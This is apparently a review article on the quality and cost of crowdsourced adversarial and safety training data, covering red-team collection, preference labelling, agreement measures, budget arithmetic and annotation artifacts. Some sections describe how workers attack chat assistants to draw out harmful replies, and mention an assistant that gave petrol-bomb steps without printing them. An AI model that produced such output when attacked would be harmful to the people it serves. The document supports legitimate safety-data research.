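# Quality and quantity in crowdsourced adversarial and safety training data

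## What crowdworkers are asked to produce, and how its quality is judged

Crowdsourced safety data consists of texts and judgements that developers buy from many people to make a language model less likely to produce harmful output. These people, called crowdworkers, take small paid jobs, usually through an online platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, or Upwork, where a client can easily pay by the hour. Some write attacks on a model, while others judge which of two replies is less harmful or mark a text as safe or unsafe. Researchers developed several of the methods before today's chatbots existed, on language tasks unrelated to safety, and some of the clearest measurements of what goes wrong come from those tasks.

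A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on more items (an item is one unit of data, such as a sentence or a pair of replies, together with its label) or on more care over each one. The choice depends on whether the larger dataset has worse items and, if it does, whether the extra items make up for it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic let workers apply their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful". They hoped, but did not claim to have shown, that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would provide about as much value for the money as a smaller dataset with more intensive checking.

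### Four kinds of data

The simplest product is a crowd-written sentence with a label. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instruction for each caption also determined its label. Workers were paid per completed task, and about 2,500 of them contributed to a corpus of 570,152 sentence pairs. A model trained on these pairs takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

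To produce adversarial examples, crowdworkers try to write inputs that a live model gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the worker receives a passage and a target label, writes a sentence that fits the label, and immediately sees the model's prediction. If the model gets the label right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten in later rounds. Other workers verify each sentence that fools the model, and the writer earns a bonus only if the sentence passes. The model's prediction differed from the writer's label on 18.54% of all items, but at least two people confirmed the writer's label in only about half of these cases (9.52% of all items). After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the collected items, including the unverified attempts that had failed to fool the old one.

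Payment rules differ between adversarial data collection projects. A bonus that depends only on fooling the model rewards muddled questions as much as hard ones. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a bonus for items that fool the model and then survive relabelling. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), workers earned an extra $0.15 for every question the model got wrong, and a separate group validated the questions afterwards.

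In a red-team conversation, the worker tries to draw harmful output from a chat assistant. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 workers in the United States to do this in open-ended dialogues, and paid them for each set of five completed conversations. The worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack, then chatted for about four turns, choosing the more harmful of two replies at each turn. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The instructions asked for creativity and one topic per attack, and deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Showing two replies gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a bad one. It also produced comparisons that the team used to train a model to score replies for harmlessness.

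A preference comparison consists of two replies to the same prompt and a label for the better or less harmful one. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons separately. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For red-teaming, they attacked the model and picked the more harmful reply. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, with roughly four per conversation.

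Experts and models have also done some of this work. Ganguli and colleagues point out that the red team for DALL-E 2, an image generator, consisted of experts chosen for their fields, whereas they knew nothing of their own workers' expertise. Models had also begun to take over labelling by 2023. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, 2023) cites evidence that ChatGPT beat Mechanical Turk workers at simple text classification. It also reports a comparison in which well-trained human labellers sorted reviews into positive and negative with 95.3% accuracy, against 93% for GPT-4. Liu's case for keeping people involved rested less on such scores than on auditing, because humans and machines make different mistakes and developers are tempted to skip the check when machine labels are cheap. The models in these comparisons are long out of date, and sorting reviews is much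 easier than judging harm, so the figures are a poor guide to who labels safety data in 2026.

### One item, from instructions to training

In an invented example, the instructions tell a worker to get the assistant to help with something it should refuse, and to click the more harmful reply at each turn. She writes that her brother-in-law wins the family quiz every year, and asks how to see his questions beforehand without him noticing. One reply suggests photographing his cards while he is in the kitchen, and the other suggests offering to write next year's quiz herself. She clicks the first reply. In the training data, that reply is labeled "rejected" and the other "chosen". Helpfulness tasks ask workers to click the better reply, so a worker who has just come from one could click the wrong reply here.

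In verification, a second worker judges the same pair without seeing the first answer, and a third may settle a disagreement. Many projects skip this step or apply it only to a sample. Bowman and colleagues sent about a tenth of their pairs for relabelling. Bai and colleagues selected workers by spot-checking their writing rather than by measuring the accuracy of their labels, conjecturing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well. They also dropped every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference. After verification, filters, which are automatic rules or models, remove, flip or flag items. A filter might delete the quiz pair because forty others use the same story.

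The surviving pairs train a reward model, which reads a conversation with a reply and returns a single score (Bai and colleagues call theirs a preference model). The gap between two scores stands for a probability. If the chosen reply scores Δ higher than the rejected one, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is

1 / (1 + e^−Δ).

If two replies score 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a worker prefers the higher-scoring one is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the workers' labels as closely as possible across the whole dataset. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model towards replies that score highly. The worker's click on the photograph therefore affects the assistant only through the patterns the reward model found in thousands of clicks.

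### Good items can make a poor dataset

A single quiz item is good if its label is correct, its text is something a person might really type, and the choice is hard enough to teach the model something. The dataset as a whole must also be varied, cover the harms that matter, and be free of shortcuts, meaning patterns that give the label away.

In one SNLI pair, the caption describes a man inspecting a uniform, and the crowdworker wrote "The man is sleeping." All five annotators correctly labelled the pair a contradiction. But the same sentence contradicts almost any caption about a man who is awake, so a worker in a hurry could reuse it many times. Bowman and colleagues saw a few cases of such reuse and told workers to stop, but habits of phrasing are harder to forbid. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that in SNLI, negation is associated with contradiction,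 clauses of purpose with the neutral label, and gender-neutral words for people with sentences that follow from the caption. A classifier can use these patterns to predict the label without seeing the caption. Even if every label in such a dataset were correct, a model could score well on it with little skill at comparing sentences.

Five defects recur in this literature. The quiz item can suffer from each of them.

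| Defect | What it is | In the quiz item |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | The label disagrees with what careful judges would give under the stated instructions | The worker clicks the wrong reply, so photographing the cards becomes the better advice |
| Invalid item | No label would be right, because the text is garbled, incomplete or off the task | Both replies are word for word the same |
| Near-duplicate | The item repeats another with small changes | The worker sends the question again with a cousin, then a neighbour, in place of the brother-in-law |
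| Annotation artifact | The way workers write leaves a pattern that lets a model guess the label without doing the task | Nearly every bad request contains "without him noticing", so a classifier flags a question about a surprise party |
| Stereotype defect | A generalisation about a social group enters through what workers write or prefer, though nobody asked for it | In story after story, the player who cannot work the buzzer is a grandmother |

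A second reader can catch an invalid item if asked to check for one. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018), three verifiers labeled each pair and answered a separate question on whether the sentence was incorrect or ungrammatical. A majority decided the label, but a single yes to the separate question was enough to discard the pair. Near-duplicates, artifacts and stereotypes are harder to catch this way because they usually show only when someone compares many items.

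Even label errors can be hard to identify, because whether a label is wrong depends on the instructions. Liu prints a conversation from Anthropic's red-team data in which the assistant gives steps for making a petrol bomb and the worker's rating is 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Liu reads this as harmful text with a harmless label. But workers were rating how well their attack had succeeded, and the advice as Liu reproduces it is muddled, so a low rating may have been fair. Using that rating as a safety label is a separate decision, and perhaps the worse mistake.

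### Random errors, shared errors and kappa

Some errors are random and differ from worker to worker, as when one misreads a sentence and another clicks in haste. Other errors are shared by many workers. For example, Bai and colleagues told workers that lying is not helpful, yet workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, presumably because few people clicked them.

The usual way to look for trouble is to have several people label the same items and count how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain the standard correction, kappa, with two people who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests. Both say "statement" for 20 and "request" for 50, so the observed agreement is 0.70. One of them uses "statement"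 for 30% of the items and the other for 40%. If they labelled independently at those rates, they would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of them. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35.

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The correction matters most when one label dominates, as "safe" does in many safety datasets. If 95% of items belong to one category, two people who label at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

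On the relabelled part of SNLI, Bowman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.70 (in a version for more than two raters), and the majority confirmed the writer's label for 91.2% of pairs. Agreement is lower for judgements of harm and helpfulness. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed roughly 63% of the time. If each side favoured the first and second reply equally often, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa only about 0.26. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentatively hard. Nobody had defined "harmful", so some of the disagreement may also reflect different but reasonable readings of the word.

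Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, report that agreement scores above 0.8 are customarily read as strong and scores near 0.6 as acceptable, but they warn that the scores indicate how consistent raters are and cannot establish that the data are good. Majority voting has a similar weakness, because it assumes one correct answer per item and can discard a right answer that only a few people gave. High agreement also does not rule out shared errors. Artstein and Poesio compare this to two witnesses with the same prejudice, who will agree and both be wrong.

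Whether labeling errors are random or shared can matter more for training a model than the agreement score does. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated both kinds of error using 3,000 artificial items whose true labels they knew. They corrupted the labels to varying degrees, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappa, and its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because some of the test labels were wrong. When the simulated rater instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and those mistakes were scored as correct when the test labels had the same bias. Measured accuracy was then too high, in the worst case even at a kappa above 0.8.

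In Anthropic's preference data, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than did the crowdworkers whose choices had trained it, as one would expect if many of the workers' errors were random and cancelled out. The workers' preference for responses with unchecked links, including broken ones, was a systematic error. Collecting more data from the same workers under the same instructions would reduce the effect of misclicks, but the preference for unchecked links would recur in the same proportion. Reidsma and Carletta found that changing the size of their simulated dataset did not markedly change the pattern in their results.

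## More items or more checks for the same money

A developer who buys n items pays a worker w to write each one and then pays for k labels on it. With the price of one label as the unit of money, the bill comes to

n(w + k).

If the texts are free, a budget that covers 12,000 labels pays for one label on each of 12,000 items or three on each of 4,000. If writing an item costs as much as five labels, the same budget buys 2,000 items with one label each or 1,500 with three. The extra checks then reduce the number of items by a quarter instead of two thirds. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis budgeted this way in *Get Another Label?* (2008) because online outsourcing had made labels so cheap that preparing an item could cost more than labelling it.

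### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine several labels is a majority vote. If each worker is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the others, three votes give the wrong answer when two or three of the workers are wrong:

3ρ²(1 − ρ) + ρ³.

When each vote has a 25% chance of being wrong (ρ = 25%), the majority of three votes is wrong 15.6% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 10.4% of the time. How much voting helps depends on how accurate the workers are. Sheng and colleagues point out that going from three votes to eleven brings little when workers are right 90% of the time, but when they are right 70% of the time, the first two extra votes raise accuracy to 78%. If workers are wrong more than half the time, adding votes makes the labels worse.

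A third vote matters only if the first two disagree, which happens for 37.5% of items at ρ = 25%. A developer who buys the third vote only in those cases gets the same final labels with an average of 2.375 votes per item instead of 3.

### What a noisy label is worth

To compare spending on more items with spending on more checks, a developer needs to know how much a model learns from a label that may be wrong. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked this out for random errors. They give the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of past searches, some of which missed contraband or caught an innocent traveller.

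Suppose the official is considering a wrong rule that misjudges 10% of travellers. If every search result is correct, the wrong rule disagrees with 10% of the results and the true rule with none. If a random 25% of results are wrong, the true rule disagrees with 25% of them and the wrong rule with 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30%. The gap between the rules shrinks from ten percentage points to five. In general, a random error rate of ρ multiplies the gap by (1 − 2ρ).

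Chance variation in an observed rate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples. The number of examples needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², and a label with noise rate ρ is worth about (1 − 2ρ)² of a correct one. For example, a worker who is wrong 25% of the time does as well as one who answers half the items correctly and flips a coin on the rest. The coin flips carry no information and obscure the other answers.

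The rule is approximate, and it suits comparisons between two noisy datasets better than comparisons with an error-free one, where a single disagreement is enough to discard a candidate rule. The same factor appears in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), which gives an upper bound on the error of a majority vote that depends on the number of votes multiplied by (1 − 2ρ)². If workers' error rate rises from 25% to 37.5%, keeping the same guarantee takes four times as many votes.

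### When three votes beat three items

At ρ = 25%, a single label is worth (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Three votes bring the error down to 15.6% and the value up to (1 − 0.3125)² ≈ 0.47. The item is now worth nearly twice as much, but it costs w + 3 instead of w + 1. The two plans are equally good when

0.25 / (w + 1) = 0.47 / (w + 3),

which gives w ≈ 1.25. Single labels win if writing an item costs less than about 1.25 labels, and triple checks win if it costs more. The table gives the value of a budget of 12,000, expressed as a number of correct labels.

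| Writing cost per item, in labels | One label each | Three labels each | Five labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1,891 | 1,509 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,418 | 1,258 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,134 | 1,078 |
| 5 | 500 | 709 | 755 |

A noise rate of 25% is plausible for judgements of this kind. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets, though some of it may be honest disagreement. With more accurate workers, the break-even point rises to about 4 labels at ρ = 10% and 9 at ρ = 5%. Buying the third vote only when the first two disagree lowers it from 1.25 labels to about 0.54 at ρ = 25%. If the texts are free, buying three votes on every item is never worth the money under this rule, because it triples an item's price but raises its value by a factor of at most 2.25.

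Red-teaming data is expensive to produce relative to checking it, because the worker has to think of an attack, write several messages and wait for the replies, while a checker only has to read. To use invented figures, suppose the writing takes ten minutes and yields four comparisons, and judging each comparison takes thirty seconds. Then w is 5, and three labels on each comparison are worth about 40% more than one label on a larger number of comparisons. Requiring the attack to beat a live model can roughly double the cost of an item, which strengthens the case for checking. Comments already posted on a website cost little to collect, so a project that labels them should usually label each one once.

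### Experiments with a fixed budget

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested the case where texts are free and only labels cost money. They took four existing datasets with several labels per item, including one of offensive and inoffensive statements, and simulated a budget of 12,000 labels. They compared 12,000 items with one randomly drawn label each against 4,000 items labeled by a majority vote of three. They trained three models of very different sizes on each set, and single labels gave better results on every task with every model. For offensive language, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority votes. Even 12,000 items with the best available labels, which would have exceeded the budget, reached only 82.0, so extra checking could have added little.

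Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached a similar conclusion from theory. When items cost nothing, their bound on the model's error favours a single label per item if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, single labels were still best with much less accurate workers, including a simulated crowd where only one worker in five was reliable and the rest answered at random. The result depends on their training method, which estimates each worker's accuracy by comparing the worker's labels with the model's predictions, and gives less weight to labels from less accurate workers. With a more conventional method, using up to five labels per item gave better results than single labels on the same simulated crowd. Khetan and colleagues also tested real crowd labels of objects in photographs, where one label per image was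 again the best use of a fixed budget.

The result reverses when items cost money. Sheng and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random in 12 datasets and priced each item at three times the cost of a label. Five votes per item beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other. They also found an exception to the rule for free items. On one dataset with 40% noise and 100 existing items, relabelling those items improved the model more than adding new ones, though new items won with 20% noise and 50 items. The models were decision trees, which may be worse at averaging out wrong labels than the rule requires.

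The developer can also relabel only the doubtful items. Sheng and colleagues bought extra labels where both the existing labels and a trained model were uncertain, and average accuracy rose to 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly. Choosing items by label disagreement alone worked badly in the long run, because it misses items whose labels agree but are wrong. If workers are right only 60% of the time, three identical labels have a 23% chance of being wrong.

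Chen and colleagues tried a version of this with real labels. They labelled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and spent the remaining 2,000 labels on the 1,000 items most likely to be wrong. The best variant scored 81.6 on offensive language, only 0.1 higher than giving every item a single label. Targeting evidently matters more when the labels are very noisy. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes another way to save money, which is to stop buying labels for an item once confidence in the answer is high enough. In simulations, the same money covered about 23% to 50% more items.

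If a developer pays for three labels per item, taking the majority vote may waste some of them. A two-to-one split suggests that the item is doubtful, but the majority label treats it as certain. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) finds that training on all the labels separately gives better models than training on the majority label if the type of model suits the data. Majority labels are more robust when it does not, but training on them produces a model whose stated probabilities don't match how often it is right. That is a drawback for a reward model, whose scores are meant to be read as probabilities.

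The size of the budget also matters, although it cancels out of the simple formula. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tuned a language model on five yes-or-no problems, with good labels costing $1 and weak ones $0.10. Weak labels alone worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and good labels alone worked best above that. Weak labels are useful when the budget is too small to buy enough good ones to train the model at all, but they add little once it can buy many good ones.

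Test data may need a different split between items and checks than training data does, but the evidence conflicts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports more stable rankings of systems from rating n documents once each than from rating n/2 documents twice each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for the same total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. The second paper's method treats variation in people's answers as part of what it measures, so its result may apply better to questions about harm, on which people differ.

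### Where the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that workers make their mistakes independently, that each item brings new information, and that all items are equally hard. Crowdsourced safety data can violate all three assumptions.

Adding more votes doesn't remove errors that all workers share. Suppose workers are wrong 25% of the time, but on 10% of items they all make the same mistake, as with the unchecked links in Anthropic's preference data. A majority vote of three workers reduces the total error to 16.7%, slightly worse than the 15.6% it would reach if all errors were independent. A hundred votes would still leave it at 10%. Better instructions, or a checker who clicks the links, would help more than another vote from the same crowd. Sheng and colleagues expected real workers to have correlated errors, but their simulations did not include any.

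Errors also concentrate on hard items. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) points out that a fully reliable worker can still mislabel an ambiguous item, while a few labels are enough to settle an easy one. Suppose half the items are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 45%. The average is still 25%, but three votes reduce it only to 21.6%. Nearly all the remaining errors are on the hard items, which in safety data are likely to be the borderline requests where a model most needs guidance.

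If most workers get a certain kind of item wrong, collecting more data can make the model more likely to learn the wrong rule. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item, both of which should be positive. The first kind makes up 10% of the data and is mislabelled 60% of the time. The second makes up the other 90% and is mislabelled 48% of the time. The correct rule, that everything is positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The rule that only the second kind is positive disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner that looks for the best fit will choose it, and more reliably as the dataset grows. The numbers are extreme, but the same could happen with a rare type of harmful request that most workers do not recognise as harmful.

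Near-duplicates make n look larger than it is. If a worker sends the same story four times with different relatives in it, the developer pays for four items and gets little more than one story with four labels. Having one story labelled four times would cost less, because the developer would pay for the writing only once. Near-duplicates can also distort the estimate of w. A worker paid by the item can fill in a template in a few seconds, which makes writing appear cheap and the formula seem to favour buying more items with fewer checks. A developer using the formula should count distinct items and divide the writing bill by that number.

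### Faster labels

A developer can also try to make labels cheaper. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that deliberately makes workers go so fast that they make mistakes. Each image appears for a tenth of a second, and the worker presses a key on seeing, say, a dog. By the time the worker reacts, several more images have appeared. In the instructions, the researchers tell workers that some misses are expected.

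The system recovers the answers by showing each worker the images in a different random order. A late key press points to the dog and the images that came after it, which differ from worker to worker. The system combines several workers' key presses using a statistical model of their reaction times, and the dog is the image they have in common. The method works because the random order makes the workers' errors largely independent, as majority voting requires.

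The fast method used five workers and took a combined half a second of labour per image. The conventional method used three workers at 1.7 seconds each, or 5.1 seconds, so the fast method was about ten times as quick. Both had a precision of 97%, meaning that 97% of the images labelled as dogs did show dogs. The researchers found no measurable increase in the workers' mental workload. They also applied the fast method to judging word similarity, topics and sentiment.

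The fast method has lower recall, so it can miss more of the dogs. This hardly matters when there are plenty of unlabelled images and the aim is to collect a set of dog pictures. It matters more in safety work, where a missed item may be a harmful reply that goes into the dataset as safe. Krishna and colleagues also restrict the method to closed questions, since nobody can write an attack in a tenth of a second, and a reply of several paragraphs takes time to read even when the instructions tolerate mistakes. Quick first passes over short texts are a more realistic use. Cheaper labels there would strengthen the case for repeated checks, because w in the formula is the cost of writing an item divided by the cost of a label, so it becomes ten times larger if labels become ten times cheaper.

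### Paying preference annotators for quality

One label from a worker who is wrong 15.6% of the time is as accurate as a majority vote of three workers who are each wrong 25% of the time. If writing the texts is expensive enough to make voting worthwhile, the developer gains by paying anything less than three times the usual price for the better label. If the texts are free, the better label is worth only up to about 1.9 times the usual price. Sheng and colleagues thought it likely that higher pay would bring better labels, but left the question to future work.

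Liu and colleagues studied how to pay for quality when the developer cannot see it directly. In their model, an annotator judges some comparisons carefully, which takes effort, and answers the others at random. Disagreement with an expert's labels on a sample is weak evidence of carelessness, because two careful people can prefer different replies. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves instead, and derive conditions under which this needs fewer inspected samples.

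They then compare two ways of basing pay on the checks. Under the first, the annotator gets a bonus only if measured quality passes a threshold. Under the second, pay rises linearly with measured quality. For each, they work out how far the developer falls short of the ideal case in which quality is perfectly visible. With m inspected samples, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/m for linear pay and to 1/√(m log m) for the bonus. Inspecting four times as many samples therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter under linear pay and to slightly less than half under the bonus. No contract can improve on the rate for linear pay.

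This result is theoretical, though Liu and colleagues illustrate it with real preference data. It concerns how fast the shortfall shrinks, so it does not show which scheme is better for a small sample. It also depends on annotators being able to vary their effort continuously. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite assumed a few fixed levels of effort and found the threshold bonus to be best. The difference may be smaller in practice, since a small bonus for every item that passes verification, as in Adversarial NLI, adds up to something close to linear pay.

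Self-consistency checks are also poor at catching errors that annotators share. An annotator who always picks the longer reply is perfectly consistent without reading either one, and would earn the full rate under such a scheme.

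## Errors, shortcuts and stereotypes in crowd-written text

A developer can buy another label for a doubtful item but must rewrite or discard a badly written one. Natural language inference, the task behind SNLI, shows most clearly how the writing goes wrong. The worker receives a caption, called the premise, and writes three sentences, called hypotheses. One is definitely true (entailment), one is possibly true (neutral) and one is definitely false (contradiction). Because workers are paid per task, they have an incentive to submit the first acceptable sentence that comes to mind.

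In an invented example, a worker is given the premise "A man in an apron is frying fish at a market stall" and must write one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that is false. A hurried worker makes the details vaguer for the first ("A person is cooking outdoors"), adds a motive for the second ("The man is frying fish to feed his children") and writes "The man is sleeping" for the third. The first sentence has a label error, because some markets are indoors. The other two labels are correct, but each sentence follows a recipe that works for almost any premise about a person. In the second, the worker also invented a family for the man, and the details workers invent about people depend on who those people are.

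In SNLI, label errors are most common for entailment, where the instructions require certainty. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, checked 300 SNLI pairs by hand and agreed with 96% of the contradiction labels, 95% of the neutral labels and 87% of the entailment labels.

### Guessing the label without the premise

The recipes leave annotation artifacts, which a hypothesis-only test measures by training a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels without the premises. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise requires both sentences, so on a dataset free of artifacts the classifier could do no better than always guessing the most common label.

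In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran this test with a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On two test sets from MultiNLI, a later corpus with premises from many kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

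The paper describes two thirds of SNLI as classifiable through artifacts. That is too strong, since about a third of blind guesses would be right anyway. The correction used for kappa gives a fairer figure:

(0.670 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343) ≈ 0.50.

The classifier did as well as it would have if workers had revealed the label in half the items and left no clue in the rest. The same calculation for MultiNLI gives about 29% of items. Both figures depend on the classifier, since a stronger one finds more clues. Proebsting and Poliak repeated the test on part of SNLI with BERT, a pretrained language model, and reached 72% accuracy.

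To find the clues, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

In the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak used, 93% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, compared with about a third of all hypotheses, a ratio of roughly 2.8. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio, so a word unrelated to the label would have a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0.

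Some clues probably came from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines gave workers a sample premise about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment said there were animals outdoors, the neutral sentence said puppies were running to catch a stick, and the contradiction said the pets were on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment, and the stick example may have started the habit of adding a purpose to neutral sentences. "Couch" is on Proebsting and Poliak's list of words that give away a contradiction.

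The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, whereas 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have produced many entailments just by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Crowd workers use many different shortcuts, so a developer who forbids one will barely lower the classifier's score. For example, none of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions.

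The artifacts' effect on a model that receives both sentences is less certain. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which the blind classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. Some of the gap may instead arise because sentences with obvious giveaways are also easier to judge. The 72.7% score is still far above chance, so the model must have learned something about comparing sentences. Proebsting and Poliak cite later work in which models that could have done well on the hypothesis alone still used the premise.

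Artifacts are widespread but not universal. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study of ten inference datasets. On six of them, models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label. Nie and colleagues report that such models do poorly on the test items workers wrote to fool a live model.

Gururangan and colleagues found that deleting the easy items is difficult, though several algorithms attempt something like it. If a developer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a clue to those labels. Models also learn true things from easy items, such as that a dog is an animal. The researchers suggest spreading the telltale words more evenly across the labels, or changing workers' prompts and training so that they use a wider range of strategies.

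### Recognising the writer

Artifacts can also be specific to one writer. Many projects screen their workers and have a small group of good writers produce most of the data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined how this practice affects three datasets: MultiNLI and two multiple-choice question sets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

In the first experiment, BERT was trained with and without a code identifying the writer of each item. The code would help only if the writer's identity was related to the answer.

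| Dataset | Items | Writers | Share written by the five most prolific | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Accuracy rose on all three, although the gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

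A model does not normally receive a code identifying the writer, but it may be able to infer who wrote an item from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to name the writer if the item came from one of the five most prolific, and otherwise to answer "other". They measured how well it identified each writer using F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five writers in CommonsenseQA, and 0.8 for the most prolific writer in OpenBookQA, who produced 24% of the items. In MultiNLI, no score reached 0.5.

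In a more serious test, Geva and colleagues checked whether a model could handle writers absent from its training data. They held back all the items by a group of five minor contributors, trained on everyone else's, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups they tried, by 12 to 23 percentage points. On CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, it fell in roughly half the cases, by up to about 10 and 5 points respectively. The CommonsenseQA figures varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence on their own.

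A model might do worse on a new writer's questions only because they are harder. To check, the researchers held back the work of one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of it into the training set, removing other items to keep the size constant. If difficulty were the only cause, accuracy on the writer's remaining items should have stayed low. In both question-answering datasets, accuracy on those items rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for each of the top five writers. Evidently a small sample was enough for the model to learn a writer's habits. In MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed, and the writers differed mostly in how difficult their items were.

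Geva and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI avoided the problem because it is large and its writers contributed more evenly. These two explanations cannot be separated with only three datasets, which also differ in their tasks. Still, the result complicates the choice between a few excellent writers and many ordinary ones. A developer who keeps only the best writers gets better sentences, but the model may learn to answer those particular people. A random test split will not reveal this, because the same writers produced both the training and test items. Geva and colleagues recommend taking test items from people who wrote none of the training data.

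### Stereotypes that nobody requested

When workers must write a sentence that might be true, they have to invent something about a stranger. If the caption describes only two women talking, the worker has to invent the topic and probably chooses whatever seems most typical.

Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, looked for social bias in SNLI. They also used PMI, but between a word in the premise and a word in the hypothesis. In an invented example, "women" appears in 1% of premises and "gossip" in 0.1% of hypotheses. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in one pair in 100,000. If they actually appear together in five, the ratio is 5, meaning that workers mention gossip five times as often as chance would predict when the premise mentions women.

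The captions describe photographs and have biases of their own, for instance in who appears doing what. To separate these from biases the workers introduced, Rudinger and colleagues counted how often caption words occurred with hypothesis words, since a link between the two points to what the worker added. For each word for a group of people, they listed the hypothesis words with the highest PMI, dropping combinations seen fewer than five times because PMI exaggerates rare coincidences. They also tested each association for statistical significance, correcting for the large number of tests.

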